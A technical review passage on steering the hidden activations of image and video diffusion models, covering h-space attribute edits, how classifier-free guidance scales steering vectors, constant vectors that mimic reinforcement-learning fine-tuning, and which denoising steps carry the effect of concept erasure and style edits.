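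The resulting vector differs from image to image and from step to step, but apparently not by much. Averaging it over 20 images gave almost the same edits, and so did averaging again over the editing steps to get one fixed steering vector. The approximation was worse for attributes missing from the training data, such as "Neanderthal", and the per-step vectors moved further from the fixed one as the run went on.

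Doubling one of these vectors strengthens the attribute, multiplying it by a negative number reverses the attribute even though only the positive direction was trained, and adding the vectors for "young" and "sad" produces both changes. Eighty people compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes, 77% for churches, and 63% for attributes outside the training data.

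Haas and colleagues found directions without CLIP. They computed the principal components of h-space, the directions along which bottleneck states vary most over many generated images, and several had a recognisable meaning. They also labelled generated faces with an attribute classifier to obtain directions for chosen attributes. Their directions can be added and subtracted too. But many are entangled, so steering towards one attribute also changes others. Haas and colleagues reduce this by projecting the unwanted directions out of the vector.

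For a single image, the bottleneck directions that change the network's output most are the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of the output with respect to the bottleneck. Kouzelis and colleagues compute these separately for regions such as the eyes or mouth. The full Jacobian would have about six billion entries, so they approximate its leading directions without storing it. A direction that strongly alters the mouth may also alter the rest of the face, so they split each region's directions into a part shared with the other regions and a part specific to that region. Directions found at a single noise level in one image also work on other images. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park and colleagues (2023) edit the noisy latent instead of the bottleneck. They treat h-space, the space of bottleneck activations, as locally flat and use it to measure distances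 between noisy latents.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, learn directions without labels. They add one of K candidate vectors at a random strength, generate the picture, and train a second network to identify the vector and its strength from the edited and unedited pictures. Distinct, recognisable changes make this task easy, but so do changes that ruin the picture. On handwritten digits, the model at first turned every sample into some fixed, meaningless pattern. The researchers stopped this by adding a discriminator, a network that penalises edited pictures it can distinguish from ordinary ones.

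Kwon and colleagues optimise each denoising step separately, using the clean image predicted at that step. Zhang and colleagues found that this failed without captions as targets, probably because different steps then learned inconsistent edits, so they computed gradients through the full chain of steps instead.

### Where linearity fails

The arithmetic works best for modest changes to one main object. Kwon and colleagues report that their edits seldom alter the overall style or the surroundings. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck itself does not cause this limit. It uses the asymmetric process to transfer painting styles in a latent diffusion model, and the bottleneck states of different artists remain in separate clusters as noise increases. On a model trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet, Kwon and colleagues found that a single orange, a pile of oranges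 and a cut orange had different bottleneck states, so they had to learn the direction from similar pictures. Haas and colleagues also obtained weaker results on churches and bedrooms than on faces.

Two groups disagree about how much random edits to the bottleneck degrade the image. Kwon and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their smile edit, and even three times that length, and still obtained realistic faces. Haas and colleagues found that random directions degrade the image. The results may differ because the groups used vectors of different lengths.

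*Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) traces the distortion caused by large bottleneck edits to the skip connections. When Jeong et al. replaced one image's bottleneck states with another's, the second person appeared against the first one's background and colours, but badly distorted. Adding the two states caused less distortion. In an ordinary run, the length of the bottleneck state correlates with the length of the skip features that join it in the next layer, at roughly 0.3 or more and most strongly at the early steps. When the two come from unrelated images, the correlation is about zero. Jeong et al. therefore rotate one state towards the other while keeping the original length, which leaves fewer artifacts. They also adjust the latent so that the skip features computed from it fit the new content better.

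Ordinary addition of a steering vector also changes the length of the bottleneck state. A vector at right angles to the state lengthens it by 0.5% if the vector is a tenth as long as the state, by 12% if it is half as long, and by 41% if it is equally long. Small edits can therefore look linear even if the useful states lie on a curved surface. *RemEdit* (2026) makes the related argument that a curved geometry in the diffusion process explains the stability of these edits better than linearity does.

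### Following the curve

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, build the rotation into the steering. They scale the bottleneck state h to length one, which places it at a point p on a sphere, and move it along the surface by an angle θ in a direction u perpendicular to p. They then restore the original length:

h_new = |h|·(cos θ·p + sin θ·u)

The direction and angle of the rotation come from StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator in which single channels control separate attributes. For each training photograph, Sun and colleagues make a StyleGAN copy and a second copy with one channel changed. They add identical noise to all three pictures and record the bottleneck states. They use the rotation from the plain copy to the altered copy because it contains only the edit, while a rotation from the photograph would also include the copy's flaws. They then move this rotation to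 the photograph's position on the sphere (parallel transport) and train one network, the Navigator, to predict it for any of the chosen channels, whereas Asyrp needs a new network for each attribute.

Sun and colleagues also run an unedited copy of the generation alongside the edited one. At each step, they compute the edited bottleneck state from the unedited run and insert it into the edited run. The Navigator was trained only on unedited states, so feeding it the edited run's states would let its errors affect its later predictions. With this change, earlier edits can no longer reach the U-Net's prediction through the bottleneck, but they can still reach it through the skip connections, which come from the edited latent. To keep the skip connections compatible with the inserted bottleneck state, Sun and colleagues use Jeong and colleagues' adjustment of the latent.

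The table compares the result with Asyrp on FID and OFlow, which measures changes outside the part of the image the edit should affect. Lower is better for both.

| Dataset | FID, Asyrp | FID, GeoNaviDiff | OFlow, Asyrp | OFlow, GeoNaviDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (human faces) | 53.91 | 26.78 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| AFHQ-v2 (animal faces) | 20.90 | 13.66 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Stanford Cars | 28.52 | 18.92 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

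The improvement is large, but the method differs from Asyrp in several ways, so we can't tell from these totals how much the curved path contributes. Sun and colleagues also add the parts one at a time and show example images. In these images, the Navigator makes the target attribute more consistent, rotation preserves more of the person's identity, and computing each edit from the unedited run helps most when the edit is strong.

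## Classifier-free guidance and steering in two passes

Kwon and colleagues edited bottleneck activations in generators that took no text prompt and needed no guidance. With guidance, a text-to-image model runs twice at each denoising step. Both passes use the same network, as in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), so anyone adding a steering vector to a layer has to choose which pass to steer.

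### The weight of an edit in each pass

We can rearrange the guided velocity v_uncond + w·(v_cond − v_uncond) as w·v_cond + (1 − w)·v_uncond. Suppose an edit changes the conditional velocity by a and the unconditional velocity by b. Subtracting the guided velocity without the edit from the one with it leaves

change in guided velocity = w·a + (1 − w)·b

At w = 4.5, the guidance scale that Meral and colleagues use with SD3.5-M, this gives:

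| Change in conditional velocity | Change in unconditional velocity | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| a | 0 | 4.5a |
| 0 | b | −3.5b |
| a | −a | 8a |

The third row has a minus sign because guidance moves the latent away from the unconditional prediction. If we steer only the unconditional pass towards older faces, the finished face should look younger.

The result in the first row depends on a close match between a and b. The net change is a + (w − 1)·(a − b), so guidance multiplies any mismatch by 3.5. If b points the same way as a, the net change is 1.7a when b is 20% shorter than a and 0.3a when b is 20% longer. If the two have equal length but point 30 degrees apart, the net change is about 2.3 times as long as a.

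Adding the same vector to the hidden states of both passes doesn't guarantee that a equals b, because the network's sensitivity J_t depends on the existing hidden states, which the prompt changes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Branch-Space Transform Coding for Diffusion Activation Quantization with Classifier-Free Guidance*, measured how similar the two passes' hidden states are, to store them in fewer bits. In the image model DiT-XL/2, the median correlation between corresponding activations in the two passes was 0.86, compared with 0.33 for deliberately mismatched pairs. This correlation between hidden states doesn't measure the size of a − b, but it suggests that the passes respond similarly, though not identically.

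### Guidance also changes how long an edit survives

These weights apply to an edit when it enters the latent. At the next step, both passes start from the altered latent, and guidance also combines their responses to the change. So in the recursion for the deviation, V_t becomes w·V_cond + (1 − w)·V_uncond.

The one-mode example shows the effect. Suppose the data have width 1 in some direction, but only width 0.5 among images that match the prompt. Let m_c and m_u be the multipliers for a displacement under the conditional and unconditional flows alone, from the formula s/√(t² + (1 − t)²s²). Solving the guided equation gives the multiplier

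m_c·(m_c/m_u)^(w − 1)

The table shows how much of a small push reaches the finished sample. Its size is 1 before guidance weights it.

| Time of the push, t | No guidance (w = 1) | w = 4.5, equal velocity changes in both passes | w = 4.5, conditional pass only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 4.58 |

In this direction, guidance makes the later steps remove more of an early edit. A push applied only to the conditional pass at t = 0.5 is initially amplified 4.5 times, but the later steps remove so much of it that it ends up slightly weaker than it would without guidance. A push at t = 0.1 keeps nearly all of its amplification. Where the prompt doesn't narrow the data, m_c equals m_u, and a push at any step keeps the full factor of 4.5. Raising the guidance scale is therefore not the same as raising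 the steering strength α, even when only the conditional pass receives the vector.

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) prove a related result in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*. When a prompt's images form several clusters, guidance makes neighbouring trajectories within a cluster converge faster late in the run. To test this on a real image model, they stopped a run partway, added small random perturbations to copies of the latent, and finished each copy. In the example they show, a futuristic city, the mean squared difference between the finished images was 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout and 0.0025 when they switched to strong guidance for the late steps.

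### Constant vectors in place of reinforcement learning

Meral and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on steering the two passes. Reinforcement learning can improve a model by scoring its generated images with a reward and changing its weights to raise the score. Their constant vectors imitate models improved this way without changing the weights.

Each steering vector is specific to a block, a stream (text or image), a guidance pass, and the early or late half of the schedule. The vectors are the same for every prompt, token and random seed. SD3.5-M has 47 block outputs, so two passes and two halves of the schedule give 188 vectors, with a total of 288,768 numbers. The weight update from reinforcement learning has 65 times as many numbers.

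To fit the vectors, they take a finished image from the improved model, add noise up to a randomly chosen level, and run both models on the result. They then adjust the vectors, separately for each pass and step bin, to reduce the squared difference between the two models' velocities. The procedure uses no reward and never runs the sampling loop, so it doesn't directly penalise errors that accumulate across steps. Even so, the vectors work over a full run of 40 steps. Fitting them instead to latents from the improved model's own sampling runs made almost no difference.

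The table shows what share of the reward gain the vectors recover. PickScore and the two HPS rewards predict human preferences. OCR checks whether the image contains the requested text, and GenEval checks whether it contains the requested objects with the right properties.

| Model and reward | Averaged differences | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore, trained without a penalty for leaving the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
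| SD3.5-M, OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video), HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video), score on visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

On PickScore, the vectors obtained by averaging the difference between the two models' hidden states point in nearly the right direction but are too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raises their gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. On text rendering, their direction is also wrong. The component of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the averaged ones keeps 96% of the gain on its own, so the largest average change in the hidden states is a poor guide to the change that makes the model spell correctly.

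The video results are narrower. Meral and colleagues evaluated six improved video models and kept the two whose reward had reliably risen. For Wan2.1, they fitted the vectors on 33-frame clips and tested them on 81-frame ones. The recovery above 100% is possible because the fit matches velocities, and the remaining mismatch can raise or lower the reward. For Wan2.2, the 95% interval is 76% to 106%.

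To check whether the size of the vectors alone explained the gain, they also tested random vectors of the same lengths, which lowered PickScore by 4.704 points, about three times as much as the fitted vectors raised it. They then trained the vectors directly with reinforcement learning, starting from zero, and got 103.6% of the original gain on PickScore and 104.6% on OCR. The fitted vectors also reproduce the side effects of reinforcement learning. With the first PickScore model in the table, the variety of images for a single prompt falls to 52% of the original model's, the same as in the improved model.

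Constant vectors did less well when the model had to learn something new, as in DreamBooth, which teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. For six fictional people, fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of DreamBooth's gain in facial similarity, while a small weight update with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. For four public subjects, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% and the weight update 94% to 100%. The vectors reproduced a toy cat's general appearance but missed its painted face. Meral and colleagues explain their main result by proposing that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards images it can already make. The DreamBooth results fit that explanation, since a steering vector can't easily supply details that the frozen network has never learned.

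### Results by pass, step and stream

They next added parts of the fitted set on their own. The figures are gains over the original SD3.5-M.

| Vectors added | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.325 | +1.416 |
| Conditional pass | +0.344 | +1.500 |
| Unconditional pass | −0.046 | −1.335 |
| Early bin | +0.309 | +1.155 |
| Late bin | +0.044 | +0.244 |
| Text stream | +0.254 | +1.310 |
| Image stream | +0.130 | +0.016 |

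The signs for the two passes follow from the formula. Their vectors point in similar directions, so when both sets are used, the unconditional change cancels part of the conditional one. Removing the unconditional vectors leaves a larger change, 4.5a, and the reward rises a little. Using only the unconditional vectors reverses the direction of the change.

On PickScore, the separate gains from steering the two passes add up to 0.165, far below the 1.416 they produce together. Saturation is a likely reason, since a stronger push in the right direction can add little once the image is good, while a push in the wrong direction can keep making it worse.

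The separate PickScore gains from the two step bins nearly add up to the full gain (1.399 against 1.416). Most of the gain comes from the early bin, even though it covers only t = 1 to 0.75. Euler's method weights each velocity change by the distance travelled in t, so the late bin has three times the total weight, yet on its own it produces less than a fifth of the full gain. However, each bin has its own fitted vectors, so the comparison is not between steering of equal strength.

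The near-zero figure for the image stream in the table needs more caution, because it reflects how one particular fit split the gain between the two streams. When Meral and colleagues fitted image-stream vectors from scratch, without text-stream vectors, the image-stream vectors recovered 91.4% of the OCR gain and 84.9% of the PickScore gain. The figures for passes and bins don't have this problem, since the procedure fits each pass and bin independently. Restricting the fit to the conditional pass, the early bin and the text stream together left 35,328 numbers, which recovered 89.5% of the OCR gain and 73.7% of the PickScore gain.

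Using separate vectors for the two passes helps more than using separate vectors for different steps. With one vector per block output, used in both passes and at all 40 steps, the PickScore gain was 1.30. Giving each pass its own vector raised the gain to 1.46. Also dividing the steps into two bins, each with its own vectors, raised it only to 1.47, so keeping each pass's vector fixed for the whole run can work nearly as well as changing it halfway.

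The vectors also transfer to other sampler settings. Meral and colleagues fitted them at 40 steps and a guidance scale of 4.5, then tested them at 20 and 28 steps and at scales of 3, 6 and 7. The vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the gain on PickScore and 85% to 101% on OCR, measured against the improved model at the same setting. Transfer across step counts makes sense because the total push in a flow model hardly depends on the number of steps. Transfer across guidance scales also makes sense, because the fit matches the improved model's velocity in each pass separately, so the weighted sum w·a + (1 − w)·b should match at any w. This doesn't hold for vectors fitted to the conditional pass alone, since their direct effect grows in proportion to w.

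### From one constant to a different change for each prompt

Joint attention allows one set of vectors that contain no information about the prompt to make a model write "Tacos Save Lives" on one image and "Fall Colors" on another.

In attention, an image token has a query q, and every token it might draw on has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to text. Suppose steering moves all the text keys by the same vector δ_key and all the text values by the same vector δ_val, and leaves everything else unchanged. For one attention head of dimension d, Meral and colleagues show that the new share m′ satisfies

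m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ_key/√d)

and that the head's output changes by

(m′ − m)·(average text value − average image value) + m′·δ_val

The shift is constant, but q, m and the averages depend on the prompt and the image token. If two image tokens each give text 20% of their attention, an exponential factor of 2 raises the first token's share to 33%, while a factor of 1/2 lowers the second's to 11%. The same shift therefore makes one part of the picture draw more on the prompt and another part less. In SD3.5-M, normalisation before attention also makes the shifts themselves differ between tokens.

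One experiment tested the route from text tokens to image tokens by making image tokens attend to the keys and values of the unsteered text tokens, with the rest of the steered model unchanged. Only 20.5% of the gain on OCR and 10.5% on PickScore remained. In the models improved by reinforcement learning, the same replacement left 26.4% and 24.5%, respectively. Blocking the opposite route, from image tokens to text tokens, preserved at least 84.4% of the gain in all four cases.

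In cross-attention, unlike joint attention, image tokens attend only to text. Adding the same vector to every key multiplies all of an image token's attention weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Adding the same vector to every value adds one fixed vector to every image token. In Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention, adding a constant only to the key input recovered about 1% of the gain on HPSv3, while adding a constant to the whole text input recovered 95%. Steering at a site that works in a joint-attention model may therefore do nothing in a cross-attention model.

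### Steering one pass, both passes, or a model with only one

One option is to steer only the conditional pass, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) does at every denoising step of a U-Net. A small α then has a strong effect, but the effect depends on the guidance scale. Raising w from 4.5 to 7 would require lowering α from 1 to about 0.64 to keep the same direct push, and the later steps would still respond to it differently. The study adjusts the strength of each method until the steered images are equally far from the originals, then compares how close they come to the target prompt, so it avoids comparing values of α.

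If both passes respond similarly to the same vector, adding it to both gives a net push close to a at any guidance scale w. This is the safer choice when users can change w, although the mismatch term still grows with w − 1. Using a separate vector for each pass, as in the reinforcement-learning study, allows more control but requires finding twice as many vectors.

Guidance-distilled models such as FLUX.1-dev have only one pass to steer. The network takes the guidance scale as an input and predicts the guided velocity directly, so an edit that changes this prediction by a changes the latent's velocity by exactly a. Konovalova and colleagues steer this kind of model through its text stream. The network has learned to reproduce an exaggerated response to the prompt and may also exaggerate its response to a change in the text tokens, so steering isn't necessarily 4.5 times weaker here than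 in the conditional pass of a two-pass model. The steering strength α has to be retuned for each model. In the tests on FLUX.1-dev, constant vectors recovered 90.0% and 96.3% of the gain, so steering doesn't need two passes.

### Guidance for only part of the run

So far w has been constant throughout the run. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) uses guidance only at middle noise levels and sets w = 1 elsewhere. It measures noise by σ, the ratio of noise to clean signal, which corresponds to t = σ/(1 + σ).

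For EDM2-XXL, a large image model trained on ImageNet, the best guidance interval ran from about t = 0.62 to 0.16 and covered 6 of the 32 steps. It improved FID to 1.40, from 1.81 with constant guidance at its best scale. The improvement came mainly from greater variety. Guidance at high noise drew the images for a prompt towards a few similar compositions, and guidance at low noise made little difference. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an interval chosen by eye, from about t = 0.84 to 0.22, allowed the guidance scale to be raised to 16 while keeping the composition and much of the variety.

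They also tried to find the harmful steps by switching guidance on or off one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over consecutive steps. Jin and colleagues' theory may explain why. Early in the run, guidance pulls every latent towards an exaggerated average of the images that fit the prompt, and this average lies closer to the more common kinds of image. When the kinds separate, guidance doesn't shrink the region that leads to a rarer kind, but few latents are left inside it. No single step decides the outcome, as with a steady early push in the two-mode example.

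Their tests also show that the benefit depends on the guidance scale, w. With ten network evaluations per image and w = 9, the average score on ImageReward, another model of human preferences, was 0.223 with constant guidance, 0.723 with guidance limited to an interval of steps, and 0.932 when guidance rose towards the middle of the run and then fell. At w = 3, constant guidance scored 0.894 and the interval only 0.602. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025), which studies discrete-token models, also recommends weak guidance early on, but strong guidance in both the middle and late steps.

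Within the middle interval, the first few steps seem to matter most. Yi and Wang (2026), in *Geometric Decomposition of Generative Feature Shift*, prompted SDXL for two objects and used guidance in only five of the 32 steps. A detector found 68.2% of the requested objects in the images when those five steps came at the start of the interval, compared with 43.9% when they came at the end. Guidance in all 16 steps of the interval gave about 74%, and using the prompt without guidance gave about 18%. The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of early guidance, because the model ran on an empty prompt for the ten steps before the interval and had to establish both objects after that.

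*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) learns the guidance scales for all steps together because early guidance affects later steps. In one of its examples, weaker early guidance left part of a picture less structured. Later steps removed that part, leaving four cups in the finished picture. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) also treats the run as a whole, deriving the distribution of outputs from integrals along the sampling path.

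A guidance interval also acts as a steering schedule. A steering vector added in the conditional pass has weight w inside the interval and 1 outside it. A vector added in the unconditional pass has weight 1 − w inside and 0 outside, where the sampler can skip that pass. If the same vector is added in both passes and they respond equally, its net weight is 1 throughout.

If a flow model uses the guidance interval and scale that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose for SDXL, and a steering vector changes the conditional velocity by the same amount at every step, about 96% of the total direct push comes from inside the interval. Most of the early bin (t = 1 to 0.75) in the reinforcement-learning study would fall outside the interval, so steering there would lose its amplification. Someone who relies on early steering would have to multiply α by w at those steps to restore it.

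It is uncertain whether that would be wise. Meral and colleagues obtained most of their gain from early vectors under constant guidance, while the work on intervals found that amplifying the prompt at the same noise levels is harmful. The two findings are compatible because they concern pushes in different directions and use different measures. FID gets worse when images lose variety, but a reward such as PickScore scores one image at a time, so it doesn't measure variety. A direct test would run the early vectors with guidance switched off at those steps, adjust α to restore their strength, and measure both reward and variety.

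## Which denoising steps matter

Meral and colleagues got most of their reward gain from vectors at early steps, but they fitted separate vectors for the early and late steps, so the vector changed along with the timing. A more informative test is to apply the same vector in only part of the run, as Konovalova and colleagues did with FLUX.1-schnell, which generates an image in four steps.

### Erasing Snoopy in a four-step model

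SHIFT suppresses a concept by subtracting its direction from the text stream at the output of each of the model's 19 two-stream blocks. It scales each token's steering direction to length one and restores the token's original length after the subtraction, so steering rotates the token without changing its length.

They steered the block's whole output so that steering would also act on the part of the concept already in the incoming state. They also tried steering the output of joint attention, inside the block. Steering erased the cartoon dog Snoopy about equally well at both sites, but it disturbed other subjects more at the attention output. The FID between steered and unsteered pictures was 56 for dogs and 74 for Pikachu at the attention output, compared with 37 and 40 at the block's output.

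The method also steers the pooled text embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt. FLUX.1 combines this vector with the noise level to set the scaling and shifting factors in its blocks, so changing the vector affects every step.

To leave unrelated prompts alone, the strength of the block vectors depends on the prompt:

α = γ·c·p/(1 − p)

Here γ is a base strength, and c is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and of the concept's name, clipped to between 0 and 0.15. The value p is a linear classifier's estimate of the probability that the text tokens still contain the concept, and the factor p/(1 − p) is capped at 20. With γ = 225, the median strength was 27.95 on prompts about Snoopy and 1.04 on prompts about five other subjects. The gate also works when the prompt omits the exact name. On prompts that mention "Charlie Brown's dog" instead, steering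 lowered the images' CLIP score for Snoopy, which measures how well they match the name, from 24.6 to 17.0.

When they tested the steps separately, Konovalova and colleagues switched off the gate c and used 80 prompts with nine seeds each. The steps are numbered from 0 to 3, and FID again compares steered with unsteered images.

| What they steered | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID, Snoopy | FID, dogs |
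|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 | – | – |
| Pooled embedding only | 26.5 | 70.3 | 15.7 |
| Blocks at steps 0–1 | 18.8 | 150.9 | 36.9 |
| Blocks at steps 2–3 | 26.5 | 70.6 | 15.8 |
| Blocks at all steps | 18.7 | 151.4 | 37.2 |
| Blocks at all steps, new vectors for each step | 18.7 | 151.9 | 37.0 |

The first two steps produce practically the whole effect. The block vectors at the late steps apparently did nothing, either to Snoopy or to anything else in the pictures. Steering at steps 2–3 lowers the score slightly, from 28.0 to 26.5, but so does changing only the pooled embedding, with the block vectors at strength zero (second row, from a separate test of steering strength). The two rows match almost exactly, and so do the FIDs for the other four subjects.

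### Why the late vectors have no effect

One possible reason is that the vector no longer points in the right direction. Konovalova and colleagues recomputed the directions at every step and compared them with those from step 0. The cosine similarity was high at step 1 and lowest at step 2 or 3 for every concept. Even the minimum was well above the value for unrelated directions, which is 0 ± 0.018.

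They argue that this drift does no harm because the text stream has little influence by the time it happens. They rely on measurements from *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which replaced the feed-forward layers in the same model with transcoders, small networks that predict a layer's output from its input using a few interpretable features. With attention held fixed, Mazur and colleagues could then split the activation of one image feature, such as "cat eyes", into contributions from earlier features in either stream. They did this for 20 pairs of prompt and image feature at each of the four steps. The text stream's share of the contributions fell from 89.9% at step 0 to 5.4% at step 3.

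These percentages describe how single image features arise, not the whole image, and the analysis leaves out the last three two-stream blocks and all the merged blocks. The same researchers also suppressed the text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each, and annotators labelled the images without knowing which condition each came from. Suppression at steps 0–1 removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, and suppression at steps 2–3 removed it from none. On a single prompt for a watercolour, the style also disappeared only with early suppression. The intervention multiplies a feature's current activation, so it would do little at late steps if the feature had already become inactive.

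Neither study fully establishes whether steering fails at later steps because the vector's direction has drifted or because the stream no longer influences the image. The last row of the Snoopy table uses fresh vectors at every step, but it includes the early steps, which are sufficient on their own. A run that applied vectors learned at steps 2–3 at those steps only is missing. If the cat still appeared in every image, drift could not be the main cause. The near-identical FIDs already suggest that the stream has lost influence, since a vector pointing in the wrong direction should have changed the images in some other way.

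The loss of influence may also be slower in some models. Mazur and colleagues found nearly the same shift from text to image in FLUX.1-dev, but in SD3.5-medium the image stream's share rose only from 8.5% to 63.9% over matching noise levels. Late steering of the text stream may therefore work better in SD3.5-medium.

Steering directions carry over well between models. Directions for nudity computed separately in FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a different concept. When Konovalova and colleagues steered the 28-step FLUX.1-dev with vectors from the four-step FLUX.1-schnell, a nudity detector found 156 exposed body parts across the benchmark's images, compared with 152 using FLUX.1-dev's own vectors and 605 without steering. Directions for related concepts are also very similar. Those for six kinds of inappropriate content had an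 average similarity of 0.89, so adding their vectors together steers mostly in one shared direction.

### Composition, style and texture

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, compared three stages of a 50-step DDIM run with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model. The early stage covers the first 20 steps, the middle stage the next 20 and the final stage the last 10. With this model's standard noise schedule, the boundaries fall at about t = 0.70 and t = 0.36 on the straight-line scale.

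They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the first, middle and last steps, on the update that a cross-attention block adds at the bottleneck. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and ran an object detector on them. For example, they labeled a feature "dog" if it was active roughly where the detector found dogs.

To change the composition, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They added the directions of the object's features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. They then used a segmentation model to locate the object in the finished image, and counted the edit as a success if the object's centre lay in the requested quarter. They tested ten objects in each of the four quarters, so the success rate expected by chance is 25%.

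Each style edit added the direction of one of three features, for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes, everywhere in the image. Across 1,000 prompts, an edit counted as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount, so an edit with random effects would succeed about half the time. The last column gives the LPIPS distance between the edited and unedited images.

| Stage | Object in the requested quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
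|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Style edits made early in denoising rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. Middle edits changed the style and kept objects where they were, and final edits changed only small details of texture. Middle edits could also change what an object was. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left of one picture at this stage, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into another book.

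The comparison of stages has two weaknesses. First, the layout edits used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage, so part of the early advantage could come from stronger steering. The style edits, however, used similar strengths (8, 10 and 10), and varying the strength of the cartoon feature didn't change the pattern in the example images. Second, each stage used features from its own autoencoder, so the steering direction changed along with the stage.

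### Reading an attribute and changing it

Tinaz and colleagues also used the same autoencoders to predict the layout of the finished image. At each position, they compared the labels of the most active features with the nouns in the prompt. Even at the first step, the predicted outlines overlapped the objects' outlines in the finished image with an average intersection over union of about 0.26. The model's own estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable at that point.

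Edits at the early steps could still move objects 80% of the time, so the model had not fully settled the layout by then. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt contain information about the layout before the network has run. A probe that finds this information shows that the hidden states contain it, but not that changing them would leave the layout the same.

How easily an attribute can be read at a step is a poor guide to whether steering will work there. Layout predictions were most accurate at the end of the run, where attempts to change the layout did no better than chance. The later hidden states represent a layout that the latent already contains, and changing that representation at one step leaves most of the latent unchanged.

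In the text stream of FLUX.1-schnell, however, concepts become harder to detect and have less influence as denoising proceeds. The classifiers of Konovalova and colleagues detected concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 0.95 at step 0 (0.5 is chance) and did less well at later steps. We can't infer from a probe alone which of these patterns a model will follow, so we need to test both detection and influence.

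### Methods that steer in the middle or late steps

Other methods avoid the early steps, even though steps 0–1 seem to produce the entire steering effect in FLUX.1-schnell. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026), for instance, concentrates its style edits late in the run. *TRACE* (2026) transfers a style to an existing picture by starting from an intermediate noise level of 0.7. Starting earlier could change the picture's layout, while starting very late would limit how much of the new style could be added.

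Part of the conflict comes from different goals. A method for changing style has to preserve the layout, and edits at early steps disturb it most. Even in the Snoopy experiment, steering at steps 0–1 changed pictures of dogs much more than steering at steps 2–3 did. The steps that give the strongest effect may therefore not be the best for a selective effect. The experiments also differ in the attribute, the intervention site, the step at which researchers learned the direction, and the noise levels their steps cover.

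Tinaz and colleagues provide the best evidence that the most effective stage for steering depends on the attribute. They kept the model, site and sampler the same, and found that steering worked best in the early stage for layout and in the middle stage for style. This fits the theory of critical windows, in which a sampler settles large differences between images before smaller ones. *DreamTour* (2026) also steers video layout early, using only the first 40% of steps and a weight that falls to zero. However, it edits the latent directly, so it provides little evidence about when hidden states can be steered.

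But the early style edits may also have failed because the separate autoencoder used for early steps had no clean direction for "cartoon". Features at the first step were less distinct than those at the last step, with an average similarity between their labels' meanings of 0.43, compared with 0.34. Applying the middle-stage cartoon feature at early steps would test this explanation.

In *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only the step at which directions were learned. They computed directions for erasing celebrities and painting styles from SD3.5-medium at early, middle or late steps, scaled them to a fixed length, and applied each at every step of generation. The celebrity results are scores from a celebrity detector, and the style results measure similarity to the original style, which equals 1 without steering. Lower is better for both.

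| Step at which they learned the direction | Celebrities | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.602 | 1 |
| Early | 0.001 | 0.162 |
| Middle | 0.020 | 0.137 |
| Late | 0.028 | 0.203 |

All three directions erase most of the concept. The early direction works best on celebrities, although Li and colleagues expected early hidden states to contain little meaning. They preferred the middle step because early and late directions altered more of the image's structure or detail. One vector may work throughout because it only has to be accurate at the steps where the text stream still has influence. This is likelier than their explanation that rectified flow follows a straight path, since the sampler's actual path curves and directions drift in FLUX.1-schnell.

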